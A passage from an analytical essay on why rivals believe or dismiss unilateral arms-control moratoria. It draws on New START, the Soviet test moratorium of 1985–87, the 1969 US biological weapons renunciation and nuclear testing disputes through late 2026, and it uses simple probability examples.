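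In March 2026, only a month after the treaty expired, Stefanovich wrote that both countries seemed to be "somewhat informally observing" its limits. It was too early to tell much about whether they would continue to do so. Building more missiles or submarines takes years, so a government that had already decided to exceed the limits might have looked much the same in March as one that intended to keep them.

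A faster way to exceed the New START limits would be to put more warheads on existing missiles. Satellites can photograph a silo but can't count the warheads on the missile inside. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The evidence that both sides are observing the limits is therefore much weaker than when inspectors were visiting.

The New START offer was still easier to believe than the missile moratorium. Both countries had lived under the limits for years, and the offer did not require Washington to overlook a disputed deployment of a banned weapon. The offer also lasted only a year, and a country with more than a thousand deployed warheads would probably lose little if the other side secretly added a few. In the worked example's terms, L was smaller, so Washington could have accepted the offer with less trust.

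### Promises that a later government may abandon

Even a rival that is sure the current leader is sincere has to consider who will govern next. The United States left the 1972 missile defence treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over military sites, in 2020. Earlier presidents had signed all three. Trachtenberg writes that Russian violations led Trump to leave the INF and Open Skies treaties. That reason may justify his decisions, but it would not reassure a Russian planner who wants to know which limits will still apply in ten years.

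These treaties allowed a party to leave after giving notice, and the United States left openly rather than breaching them in secret. Its withdrawals are therefore weak evidence of whether it would cheat during a moratorium, but they are relevant to how long an American promise is likely to last.

However, American promises have often survived changes of government. The missile defence treaty lasted for thirty years and the INF Treaty for more than thirty, under presidents of both parties. The nuclear testing moratorium has survived every change of president since 1992. But these examples are unusually long-lived, and a president can drop a moratorium without the notice that a treaty usually requires.

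Suppose a rival is certain that the present government will keep its moratorium. It sees an even chance of a new government during the period that matters, and thinks a new government would have a 30 per cent chance of ending the pause. The moratorium's credibility is then

1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85,

which is just below the trust threshold of 6/7 in the worked example.

Long-serving leaders do not necessarily make more durable promises. Putin declared the missile moratorium, and his government ended it six years later. He was also president when Russia suspended New START and withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty. A rival might worry less about elections in Russia than in the United States, but it would still have to worry about Putin changing his mind. When he leaves office, outsiders may know less about his successor's aims than they would about those of the main candidates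 in an American election.

A new leader can't easily escape a predecessor's bad record. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared cases in which the leader who had backed down was still in office with cases in which someone else had taken over, and found no statistically significant difference in the risk of a new challenge. If this also applies to broken promises, rivals may distrust a new government because of its predecessor's record, while still doubting that it will honour its predecessor's commitments.

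A state can reduce doubts about whether future leaders will keep its promise by making the promise shorter. Putin's one-year offer on New START would have expired well before the end of Trump's term, so Washington did not have to guess what the next American president or Russian leader would do. But a missile or submarine programme can take a decade or more, so a one-year promise would tell a government little about whether to start one.

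## Bias or unwillingness: why Washington dismissed the Soviet moratorium of 1985

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and did not test again for almost nineteen months. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time. American officials declined to join the moratorium, saying that Moscow had broken one before, that nobody could yet verify a halt well enough, that the offer was propaganda, and that the United States needed to test.

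Washington's reason for dismissing the moratorium matters because better inspections can win over only a government that really fears cheating. American officials may also have been sincere but biased, distrusting a Soviet offer they would have taken seriously from another government.

### How hostility can colour a judgement

In 1962 the political scientist Ole Holsti published a study of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s. Holsti used Dulles's public statements to track how Dulles's opinion of the Soviet Union changed with Soviet behaviour. When Dulles thought the Soviets were becoming less hostile, he tended to attribute this to weakness or failure, and his general opinion of them hardly improved. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, for example, Dulles told reporters he would rather have those men standing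 guard than making atomic bombs.

If a leader interprets a rival's hostile acts as hostility and its friendly acts as weakness, nothing the rival does can show goodwill. This is close to Mercer's account of how people explain a rival's behaviour. A leader who sees a moratorium as weakness may also decide to press harder. But Holsti studied only one man, and a suspicious interpretation can be correct. Soviet leaders, for example, may well have cut the army because they needed the workers.

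Reactive devaluation means valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it. The psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues tested this on Americans they stopped in the street. They described a plan for the two superpowers to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and abolish the rest over about fifteen years. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed such a plan in January 1986, when he extended his test moratorium. The researchers told some people that the plan was Gorbachev's, others that it was President Reagan's, and others that it came from unnamed strategy analysts. They counted only the answers of people who said they had not heard of the plan before.

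| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan even-handed or good for the United States |
|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

The study circulated as a manuscript, and most readers know it from Ross's later summaries. The effect also appeared in another conflict, although Ross took part in that research too. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies. In one, Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by the Israeli government lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In another, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

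Jewish hawks also thought that a proposal attributed to their own dovish government was relatively bad for their people and good for the Palestinians, while Jewish doves did not. The effect therefore seems to depend on whether people distrust the author, not just on the author's nationality. Maoz and colleagues also explored whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who proposed them. For instance, people might see a "temporary" halt as a first step if a friend suggests it, but as a trick if an enemy does.

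These results don't necessarily show that people are irrational. A buyer who knows little about cars might reasonably wonder why the seller is so keen on a particular deal. According to *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes, people who are unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably consider who supports it.

The street survey gives a rough idea of how suspicious a rational person would have to be. Suppose someone thinks the analysts' plan has an 80 per cent chance of being acceptable, but lowers that to 44 per cent on hearing that Gorbachev wrote it. The odds fall from 4 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1. By Bayes' rule, this drop is justified if Gorbachev was about five times as likely to propose such a plan when it was bad for the United States as when it was acceptable. Many Americans in the 1980s might have believed that. Treating shares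 of respondents as one person's probabilities is crude, but the calculation suggests that the survey cannot distinguish bias from ordinary caution.

The experiments asked people whether a plan was fair, but a government considering a moratorium must predict whether its rival will keep a promise. Officials also know much more about weapons than pedestrians do, so the name of a plan's author may influence them less.

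In a 2014 book, Keren Yarhi-Milo examined what evidence people use to judge an adversary's intentions. She compared British judgements of Nazi Germany with American judgements of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. She found that leaders relied heavily on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings with the other side's leaders, while intelligence agencies paid more attention to the adversary's weapons and forces.

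If she is right, a moratorium may not impress either group much. Leaders do not learn about it through personal meetings, and it does not reduce the rival's arsenal.

### Nineteen months without a Soviet test

Gorbachev took office in March 1985 and in April announced a moratorium on deploying SS-20 missiles. Reagan answered that a freeze would preserve a huge Soviet advantage. The same month, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reported that Moscow was also ready to stop nuclear testing from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima.

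Gorbachev raised the idea with Reagan in a letter of 10 June. He wanted the two countries to bring into effect two 1970s treaties limiting the size of underground explosions, resume talks with Britain on a complete ban, and work for a moratorium by all the nuclear powers. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, George Shultz passed the letter on and commented that at first glance it contained nothing particularly new.

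Gorbachev spent much of the letter attacking the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. He wrote that on vital matters of security "neither side can or will rely on assurances of good intentions". He was referring to American assurances that SDI was purely defensive, but Washington could have raised the same objection to his moratorium.

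At the end of July, Gorbachev declared a moratorium that would last from 6 August until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also stopped testing. He told Reagan privately only a day before he told the world, and Bidgood and Revill think this helped persuade American officials that the moratorium was a "grandstand call". Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union, later wrote that Soviet leaders typically went public at once when they did not expect an agreement.

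The Americans had their own proposal, which was to invite Soviet experts to the Nevada test site to measure the size of an American explosion. Matlock (1985), in *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev*, mentioned on 18 July that the State Department was already preparing the invitation. When Gorbachev's letter arrived, officials hurried to issue the invitation as "a counter to the Soviet ploy". A White House spokesman announced it to reporters just before Gorbachev made his own announcement. The Soviet news agency TASS then dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

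Each government had been working on its proposal for some time, and each treated the other's as a publicity stunt. This looks like reactive devaluation on both sides, but the timing gave each some reason for suspicion, since both were competing for publicity.

On 1 August a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Georgi Kornienko, said he hoped Washington had not "said its last word", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Await U.S. Reply on A-Tests* (1985). A few days later Reagan said the United States would join a permanent ban, but only after it had matched Moscow militarily. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* adds that a White House spokesman then explained the president was not proposing anything new.

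On 5 December Gorbachev improved his offer, writing to Reagan that American inspectors could visit the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating if the United States joined the moratorium. Time magazine called the offer deliberately vague, but reported that the administration suddenly "began listening", because the Soviets had refused such access for 25 years. By the end of the month, however, Reagan had decided to continue testing.

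Gorbachev extended the moratorium anyway in January 1986, in May after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and again in August. Meanwhile, scientists from the two countries were working on verification without waiting for their governments. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) describes how Soviet scientists whom Gorbachev listened to approached private American organisations because they knew that any Soviet initiative also had to work in Washington.

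In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the main Soviet and American test sites. In July American seismologists began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site, and they later added two more stations in the region. Their instruments could detect much smaller explosions than instruments farther away could. They could also measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which seismologists need to know to estimate the size of an explosion.

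The stations were limited proof of a halt because they did not cover the other Soviet test site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, and operated only with Soviet permission. But a government planning secret tests at Semipalatinsk would have taken a considerable risk by letting foreign seismologists work nearby.

In December 1986 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February. Soviet officials had the Americans at the seismic stations switch off their instruments during the tests.

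### What would have changed Washington's answer

A government's stated reason for refusing a moratorium may not be the one that matters. One way to test it is to identify what should change the government's answer if the reason is genuine, then check whether the answer changed when that happened.

| Possible reason for refusing | What should make the government more willing |
|---|---|
| Moscow may be testing secretly | Inspectors, or seismometers near the test site |
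| Moscow may suddenly resume | A longer record of restraint, or an American test site that stays ready |
| The idea comes from an enemy | The same idea from an American |
| The United States wants to test | An end to its need for tests |

There is little sign that officials thought Moscow was testing secretly during the pause. The Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (4)* (1985), a folder of White House papers, includes a draft reply to Gorbachev in which Reagan doubts the "seriousness" of the proposal because Gorbachev had announced it publicly at once and the Soviets had apparently sped up their own testing beforehand. He does not suggest that they would keep testing in secret.

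An American analysis of one of the moratorium's extensions, also in the Reagan Library, concluded that Soviet leaders thought the extension's political benefits outweighed any military risks. The analysts probably would not have discussed the military risks of the pause if they had thought it was fake.

Officials had better reason to fear that the pause would end suddenly. Matlock recalls that many of them remembered that the Soviet Union had broken the earlier moratorium in 1961, and were determined "never to be taken in again". The White House made the same argument publicly in a statement of 19 December 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985).

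The memory was probably sincere, but it explains little about the decision. The United States was testing about once a month in Nevada, so it had crews, equipment and prepared holes. If it had joined the moratorium for five months and the Soviets had then resumed without warning, it could probably have restarted quickly. A pause of several years would have been riskier, because experienced people might have left and the laboratories might have lost some skills.

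Americans also proposed a test ban, so Washington's response to them offers a rough version of the street survey, testing whether it rejected the idea because it came from Moscow. In 1984 the Center for Defense Information, a private American group that opposed what it considered excessive military spending, proposed a worldwide test ban in a letter to Reagan. The State Department rejected the proposal before Gorbachev came to power, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some members of Congress also wanted Reagan to negotiate a full ban with the Soviets, but their resolution did not change his policy.

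The comparison is imperfect, because officials may have distrusted these Americans almost as much as they distrusted Gorbachev, just as Jewish hawks in Maoz's study disliked their own government's proposal. A permanent worldwide ban would also have been a larger commitment than five months without tests. Still, even before Gorbachev's proposal, the administration had refused to stop testing, so his name on the proposal can't have been the main reason it said no.

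Gorbachev's offer of inspectors was a better test of the American position. If Washington had refused mainly because it could not check for cheating, it should have explored the offer carefully before deciding. Reagan gave his decision on 23 December in the White House's then-secret *National Security Decision Directive Number 203* (1985). He wrote that as long as the United States and its allies had to rely on nuclear weapons, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests". He described this as established policy and traced it to a 1982 directive.

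Reagan agreed to discuss verification with Soviet experts, but he wanted the talks to cover the two unratified treaties, which allowed underground tests of up to 150 kilotons, rather than a halt to testing. Perfect inspections would have made these treaties easier to ratify but would not have brought an American moratorium any closer.

The White House had already set out its conditions for a complete ban in the statement of 19 December. It wanted deep and verifiable arms reductions, much better verification, more confidence-building measures, a better balance of conventional forces, and a world in which nuclear deterrence was less essential. Only some of these conditions concerned cheating, so Gorbachev could have met all of those and still been years away from an American halt to testing.

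The administration had several uses for further tests. It was modernising its nuclear forces, and it said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and safe. Some research for SDI also required nuclear explosions, including work on a laser powered by one. In September 1985 Reagan wrote in his diary that he would not trade SDI for a Soviet offer to reduce weapons.

*Negotiating Primacy* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the United States had long used arms control to limit Soviet advantages while leaving itself free to exploit its lead in advanced technology. A mutual test halt would have restricted work in which the United States hoped to gain an advantage.

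Washington's refusal therefore seems to have come mainly from unwillingness, which no amount of credibility could have overcome.

### Was the fear of cheating a pretext?

A government uses a pretext when it gives a public reason that plays little part in its decision. The American case fits this definition only partly, because officials did not hide their wish to test. On 19 December, the White House said that the United States needed tests for its deterrent and described verification as "quite separate" from a moratorium. Reagan also complained publicly about not being able to catch up.

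Washington's fear of Soviet cheating on the two older treaties seems to have been sincere. In August 1985 officials drafted a letter from Shultz to the new Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. It proposed that experts from each country visit the other's test sites to develop better monitoring. If they succeeded, the administration would ask the Senate to approve the treaties and be prepared to negotiate a lower limit on the size of tests. In the draft, Shultz acknowledges that some people in Moscow might see the American concern about verification as propaganda or an excuse for spying, but insists that it is real.

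A draft shows what some officials were willing to propose, not what the government had decided. But the two countries measured explosions at each other's sites in 1988, and they ratified both treaties in 1990. Washington ratified an agreement it wanted once better verification became available.

US officials used verification more like a pretext when they argued against the moratorium. They presented their refusal as caution about Soviet behaviour, but they would still have refused if the verification problem had been completely solved. They may not have seen this as dishonest, because they may have been sincerely concerned about verification even though it did not decide their answer.

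Hostile images may have had a less direct effect. Reagan thought the United States needed nuclear tests because it needed nuclear weapons, and he thought it needed the weapons largely because he saw the Soviet Union as a threat. An exaggerated fear of Moscow could therefore have made testing seem more valuable, even if officials judged the moratorium fairly. We cannot determine from the documents how much of that fear was exaggerated.

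Some evidence also suggests that Washington's image of the enemy was not completely fixed. In August 1985 Reagan ordered officials to look for other ways to limit testing. In 1986 American analysts noticed that Gorbachev was complaining that nobody took his peace proposals seriously, and that he seemed to be trying a new approach after Chernobyl. In a paper now in the Reagan Library, they described him as striving for a "more serious image". The phrase does not make clear whether they thought he had become more serious or only wanted to look it.

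Reagan and Shultz may have been more open than the people around them. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton argue that both men took Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons seriously but met strong resistance from the rest of the government and from NATO allies. This fits Yarhi-Milo's view that leaders and agencies rely on different evidence, since Reagan and Shultz had met Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. A better personal impression of Gorbachev may have made Reagan more willing to negotiate, but it did not persuade him to stop testing. He issued his directive on testing only a month after the Geneva meeting.

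### The case for suspicion

American suspicion of Gorbachev's motives was reasonable in August 1985. He had been in power for less than five months, and he offered a five-month pause just after the Soviets had carried out what some American officials considered an unusually large number of tests. *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the moratorium a political move to exploit the Hiroshima anniversary after Moscow had finished its testing for the year. Heritage was campaigning against limits on testing, but its point about the timing was fair.

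The administration also believed that Moscow was breaking other agreements. That autumn, American officials told Britain that the Soviets had "likely violated" the 150-kilotonne limit, in a message since published by RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University. The charge relied on yields estimated from distant seismic recordings, and the estimates were uncertain because seismologists knew too little about the rock under the Soviet site. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the recordings were consistent with Soviet compliance. The suspicion was therefore probably mistaken, but it was easier to hold in 1985, before American scientists had worked in Kazakhstan.

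Some officials suspected that Gorbachev wanted to slow down SDI, and they seem to have been at least partly right. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet paper, prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit, on how testing limits could restrict American work on directed-energy and space weapons. The moratorium could still have been sincere, since a state that benefits from a mutual pause has a good reason to keep it.

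The case for suspicion became weaker as the pause continued. Suppose an American official begins with a 20 per cent estimate that Moscow sincerely wants a lasting mutual halt. Suppose also that a sincere Soviet government would extend the moratorium 90 per cent of the time while the United States kept testing, but one that only wanted publicity would do so 50 per cent of the time. After the three extensions of 1986, the estimate should rise to

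(0.2 × 0.9³) / (0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.5³) = 0.59.

But if a government that only wanted publicity would extend the moratorium 80 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 26 per cent. Analysts who thought the political benefits of an extension outweighed its military risks would have leaned towards the lower figure, because even an insincere government would have reason to continue a policy that was winning it admirers.

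Unlike in the breakout of 1961, the Soviets announced in advance what would end the pause, and they resumed testing in 1987 only after the United States had tested that year. The moratorium did prove temporary, but the Soviets had made it conditional on the United States stopping too. The United States kept testing, so Washington never found out how long Moscow would have kept a mutual pause.

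## What disbelief does to a moratorium's effect

A government that doubts a moratorium can continue its own programme, as Washington did in 1985, or pause and prepare to restart. It can also build its forces on the assumption that the other side is cheating. Each of these responses makes the moratorium less effective, and the declaring state can usually see at least some of them.

### From doubt to hedging

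Military planners often prepare for things they consider unlikely. Suppose a planner sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival is secretly testing a new warhead. If a defence against that warhead would take ten years to build, he may want to start now. If he does, the moratorium has no effect on what his country builds, even though he thinks the rival is probably keeping it.

Such preparations can make the declaring state doubt its rival in turn. Suppose two states have both stopped testing, and each sees a 90 per cent chance that the other will keep the pause. Each also has the trust threshold of 6/7 (about 86 per cent) from the worked example. One of them then records an ambiguous tremor and readies its test site as a precaution. If half of honest states would do the same, and every state planning to break the pause would, the other state's estimate should fall from 90 per cent to

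(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.82.

That is below its threshold, so it should resume testing, although nobody has broken the pause and the tremor may have been an earthquake.

A rival's doubt also weakens support for the moratorium within the country that declared it. A leader who declares a moratorium usually has to defend it against officials who wanted to keep testing. If the rival goes on testing, those officials can argue that the country is getting nothing in return for its restraint. As they gain support, the moratorium becomes less likely to last, which gives the rival more reason to doubt it.

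A moratorium can last even when rivals distrust each other. India and Pakistan have never trusted each other much, yet both have kept their nuclear testing moratoria since 1998. Disbelief probably threatens a moratorium least when the declaring state would want to stop regardless of what its rival did.

### When each side expects the other not to believe it

Two governments can both prefer mutual restraint and still fail to achieve it because of second-order distrust. Each may think the other is willing to stop but doubt that the other believes the same of it. Schelling described a similar problem in 1960, in which a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but the householder may fear that the burglar expects him to shoot and will therefore fire first.

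Suppose a rival with the 6/7 threshold is 95 per cent sure that the other state wants mutual restraint. It is also 90 per cent sure that, if so, the other state trusts it enough to hold back. The chance that the other state will hold back is then

0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855,

which is just too low. If the other state reasons in the same way, both will go on testing although both would rather stop.

Better monitoring by one side solves only part of this problem. A government with excellent satellites may be confident that its rival has stopped. But if the rival has poor satellites, the government still has to worry that the rival suspects it of continuing. Both sides need good information, and each needs to know that the other has it.

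Second-order distrust is hard to identify, because a government that simply wants to keep testing can also say that its rival would never trust it.

According to Cleobury, many people want the five official nuclear powers to renew their testing moratorium, ideally in a joint statement promising not to be the first to resume. Such a statement might reduce second-order distrust a little, because each government would know that the others had accepted the same terms, though it would not prove that any of them was sincere.

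### The American renunciation of biological weapons

The United States went much further than a moratorium requires when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. It began destroying its stocks and converting its facilities in July 1971, and the press reported widely on the work. Bidgood and Revill quote Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, as saying that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers unquestionably followed these reports. The United States also published more about its research, and the Soviet health minister accepted its invitation to visit a converted facility.

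Some Soviet officials still thought Nixon's announcement was a deception. Sergei Rogov, who directed a Moscow institute that studied the United States, later said that the Soviet military "would not have believed the US assurances" whatever the Americans did to prove them. Ken Alibek became deputy head of the main Soviet biological weapons organisation and left for the United States in 1992. In his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, he wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the announcement and thought the Americans were only hiding their programme better.

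They had some reason to be suspicious. Nixon kept a research programme for defence against biological weapons, and researchers who study a disease to make a vaccine learn some of what they would need to make a weapon. A state can also grow new stocks of bacteria after destroying the old ones.

Soviet intelligence about the American programme may have made the renunciation look even stranger. By 1969, large American trials on land and at sea had made the weapons seem much more promising. Nixon's science advisers had nevertheless concluded that the weapons acted slowly, kept badly in storage and had unpredictable effects. A Soviet analyst who knew about the trials but not the advice would have thought the United States was giving up the weapons just as they began to work.

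Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the United States had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological weapons programme. If he was right, American intelligence was undermining other officials' efforts to prove that no such programme existed.

The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s but grew enormously after the renunciation. In the early 1970s Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in violation of the 1972 convention banning biological weapons.

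Soviet leaders had reasons to expand the programme whether or not they believed Nixon. Soviet biologists, led by Yuri Ovchinnikov, told them that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapons, and the scientists wanted money for a field in which their country had fallen behind. If the United States really had stopped, a secret programme would also have given Moscow a weapon that its rival lacked. In the terms of the worked example, G may have been negative, in which case even complete belief would not have led Moscow to stop.

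The testimony about disbelief is also weaker than it first appears. Alibek joined Biopreparat in 1975, after the expansion had begun, so he can tell us more about what its staff believed than about why the leadership created it. Rogov described the military's attitude many years afterwards. Managers also had a reason to tell their staff that the Americans were cheating, because it made the work seem necessary. Alibek wrote that a visit to former American weapons sites in December 1991 convinced him that the American programme no longer existed. Disbelief probably made the Soviet programme easier to justify, but it does not seem to have been the main reason the programme grew.

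Meanwhile, Soviet diplomats were moving towards a treaty. Moscow had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, while Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons first. In August 1970, nine months after Nixon's announcement, American diplomats reported signs that the Soviet position was changing. Moscow submitted its own draft of a separate biological weapons ban the following spring, and on 5 August 1971 the two superpowers presented identical texts. The convention opened for signature in April 1972.

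Bidgood and Revill think Nixon's decision helped build momentum for the convention, although pressure from other governments mattered too. The superpowers weakened the British draft considerably, and they seem to have used the talks partly to help reach nuclear agreements they cared about more. Soviet diplomats could therefore welcome a treaty without believing the Americans had disarmed. The final text provided for no routine inspections, so a government that planned to cheat risked little by signing.

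The United States kept to its renunciation even though the Soviet Union did not match it, because US advisers saw little military use for the weapons and the country had a large nuclear arsenal. Officials did not need to justify the sacrifice by pointing to Soviet restraint.

### The nuclear test moratoria since 2023

American and Russian leaders have both justified loosening their commitments on nuclear testing by pointing to other countries' behaviour.

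| Date | Step | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Russia withdraws its ratification of the test-ban treaty | To match the American position |
| October 2025 | Trump orders testing "on an equal basis" | Other countries' testing programmes |
| November 2025 | Putin asks for proposals on preparing for tests | Trump's order |
| August 2026 | A senior American official defends preparations to resume explosive testing | Suspected Chinese tests |
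| November 2026 | Russia repeats that it would respond to a test | Possible tests by the United States or others |

Kommersant notes that Russia matched the position of the United States by withdrawing its ratification, since the first Trump administration had said it would not seek to ratify the treaty. Moscow still promised to hold back as long as Washington did, according to Panamericana, a Peruvian broadcaster.

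Russia still helps to monitor the ban. It completed the last of its 32 monitoring facilities in December 2023, a month after the withdrawal, and Floyd confirmed in his interview with Kommersant that it continues to send their data to Vienna. This is modest evidence of restraint, because a government planning large secret tests would have little reason to help others detect them, though it could switch the stations off later.

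Trump gave his order at the end of October 2025, shortly after Russia announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which had involved a nuclear explosion. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, two American security analysts, Lewis and Stein (2025), read the order aloud on their podcast and could not tell what it meant. Trump had addressed it to the Department of War, but the Department of Energy would run an explosive test. He might have meant missile flights. The United States already conducts these regularly, along with experiments on warhead materials that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

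Other officials did little to clarify the order. Vice President Vance said the arsenal worked but the government had to keep checking it. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, spoke of "resuming testing". A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions.

Trump said Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were testing, according to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets.

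Trump's testing order may have referred only to missiles, but Russia prepared for the possibility that he meant nuclear explosions. On 5 November 2025 its defence minister, Andrei Belousov, recommended immediately starting preparations for full-scale tests on Novaya Zemlya, and Putin asked officials for proposals.

American officials then made the explosive interpretation more plausible. In February 2026, after Washington accused China of a secret test, Yeaw said the United States would return to testing on an "equal basis". According to TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, he argued it had to respond to a new standard set by its rivals. Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, warned of a "domino effect" and said the White House would be to blame.

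If the United States conducted tests like the ones it alleges, they would be small and muffled. Other governments would then have the same difficulty judging American tests as Washington has had with the tremors near Lop Nur, and might assume the tests were larger than they were.

In August Yeaw told a military conference in Omaha that suspected Chinese testing justified American preparations to resume explosive tests, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. How far the preparations had gone is unclear, since Kimball saw no active steps towards a test that year. On 24 September Russia's foreign ministry described American statements about preparing for tests as a threat to the existing moratorium, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported.

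Work at the test sites has added to the suspicion. In 2023 CNN published satellite images, which Lewis had helped to analyse, showing new tunnels, roads and buildings at the Russian, Chinese and American sites. Such work may be a precaution, or it may be preparation for breaking the moratorium, as it was in 1961.

Even the American experiment of September 2026, which was meant to improve the detection of secret tests, came with a warning to rivals. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said it sent a clear message that nobody would outdo the United States under this administration, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên's report *Mỹ thử nghiệm nổ ngầm dưới lòng đất với mục đích gì?*.

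Despite this, no state had openly resumed explosive nuclear testing by 19 November 2026. Speaking to Kommersant four days earlier, Ulyanov had repeated Russia's conditional promise and complained that Washington had offered no proof of its accusations against Russia and China.

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear risks. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that they promised further dialogue but announced no concrete arms control agreement. Kimball says in the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

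It is hard to say how much of this comes from disbelief. China calls the American accusation a pretext, and Washington may want to test for reasons of its own. But the United States has carried out more than a thousand tests, compared with China's 45, so it has a good technical reason to want the pause to last. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. If they are right, the United States would do better not to test, as long as it was confident that China and Russia were not testing either.

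Conditional promises are fragile when the parties can't check each other well. Suppose the United States, Russia and China would each test only in response to another's test, but each has a 2 per cent chance every year of wrongly concluding that another has tested and resuming its own tests as a result. Even though none of them wants to end the pause, the chance that it will last ten years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent.

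### The moratoria on fissile material

The American, British, French and Russian moratoria on producing fissile material for weapons have also failed to bring in other states, but disbelief is probably not the main reason. According to Cleobury, a group of governments that support a production ban has endorsed voluntary moratoria as an interim step. This has not persuaded China, India or Pakistan to declare their own. India favours a ban but does not think a moratorium would bring China and Pakistan to the negotiating table.

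Even if China completely believed these moratoria, which a rival could reasonably doubt because they are hard to check, it might gain little by joining them. The United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000 warheads, and China a little over 600. If all three stopped producing fissile material, China would find it harder to close this eightfold gap, while the other two could reuse material from old warheads. China says that the United States and Russia must make large cuts before it accepts limits. Pakistan similarly objects to a ban on new production because it would leave India's existing stocks untouched.

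Inspectors could remove doubt about whether the four states had stopped, but they would not change these calculations. The four states also gave up relatively little, because they had accumulated large stocks during the Cold War. They may be sincere about their moratoria, but countries with smaller stocks would give up more by doing the same.

### What can survive disbelief

A moratorium can delay an arms race even if nobody believes it, because a state that observes its moratorium slows its own programme. In a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, Rabia Akhtar argues from the experience of India and Pakistan that unilateral steps may not lead to negotiated agreements, but can gain time and make a rival's behaviour more predictable. Stefanovich makes a similar claim for Russia's missile moratorium. The delay is worth less if the rival uses it to get ahead.

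A moratorium can also make it politically damaging to be the first to resume testing. Trump has justified testing by saying that others are already doing it, and Putin has said that Russia would test only in response. Neither has claimed a right to test first. Soviet leaders seem to have felt the same pressure in 1961, when the CIA thought they had hoped the Americans would resume testing first.

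However, this penalty also gives a government that wants to test a reason to accuse its rival of having already started testing. The accusation may only need to persuade voters at home, especially if the alleged test was too small for the international network to identify. Better monitoring would therefore protect the moratorium from false accusations as well as from secret tests.

A norm can outlast trust between particular governments. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and fewer than a dozen afterwards, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since, and none of them had signed the treaty. The norm may not have caused this restraint, since the major powers may have had little need for more tests.

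Governments still invest in the norm against testing while they accuse one another of breaking it. In November 2026, about 250 experts, including Russians, took some 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia to practise inspecting a suspected test site.

Public threats to test may weaken the norm before anyone breaks it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the General Assembly in August that "even contemplating such a course is dangerous", Lederer reported. Such threats give other governments more reason to ready their own test sites, which would let them resume testing sooner if they later decided to.

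The norm against biological weapons survived two decades of Soviet cheating, but it did not stop the Soviet weapons programme. When an anthrax leak killed people in Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat because they could not defend the work that had caused the leak. Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, but American officials have continued to doubt that Russia ended all of it.

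## What has made some declarations believable

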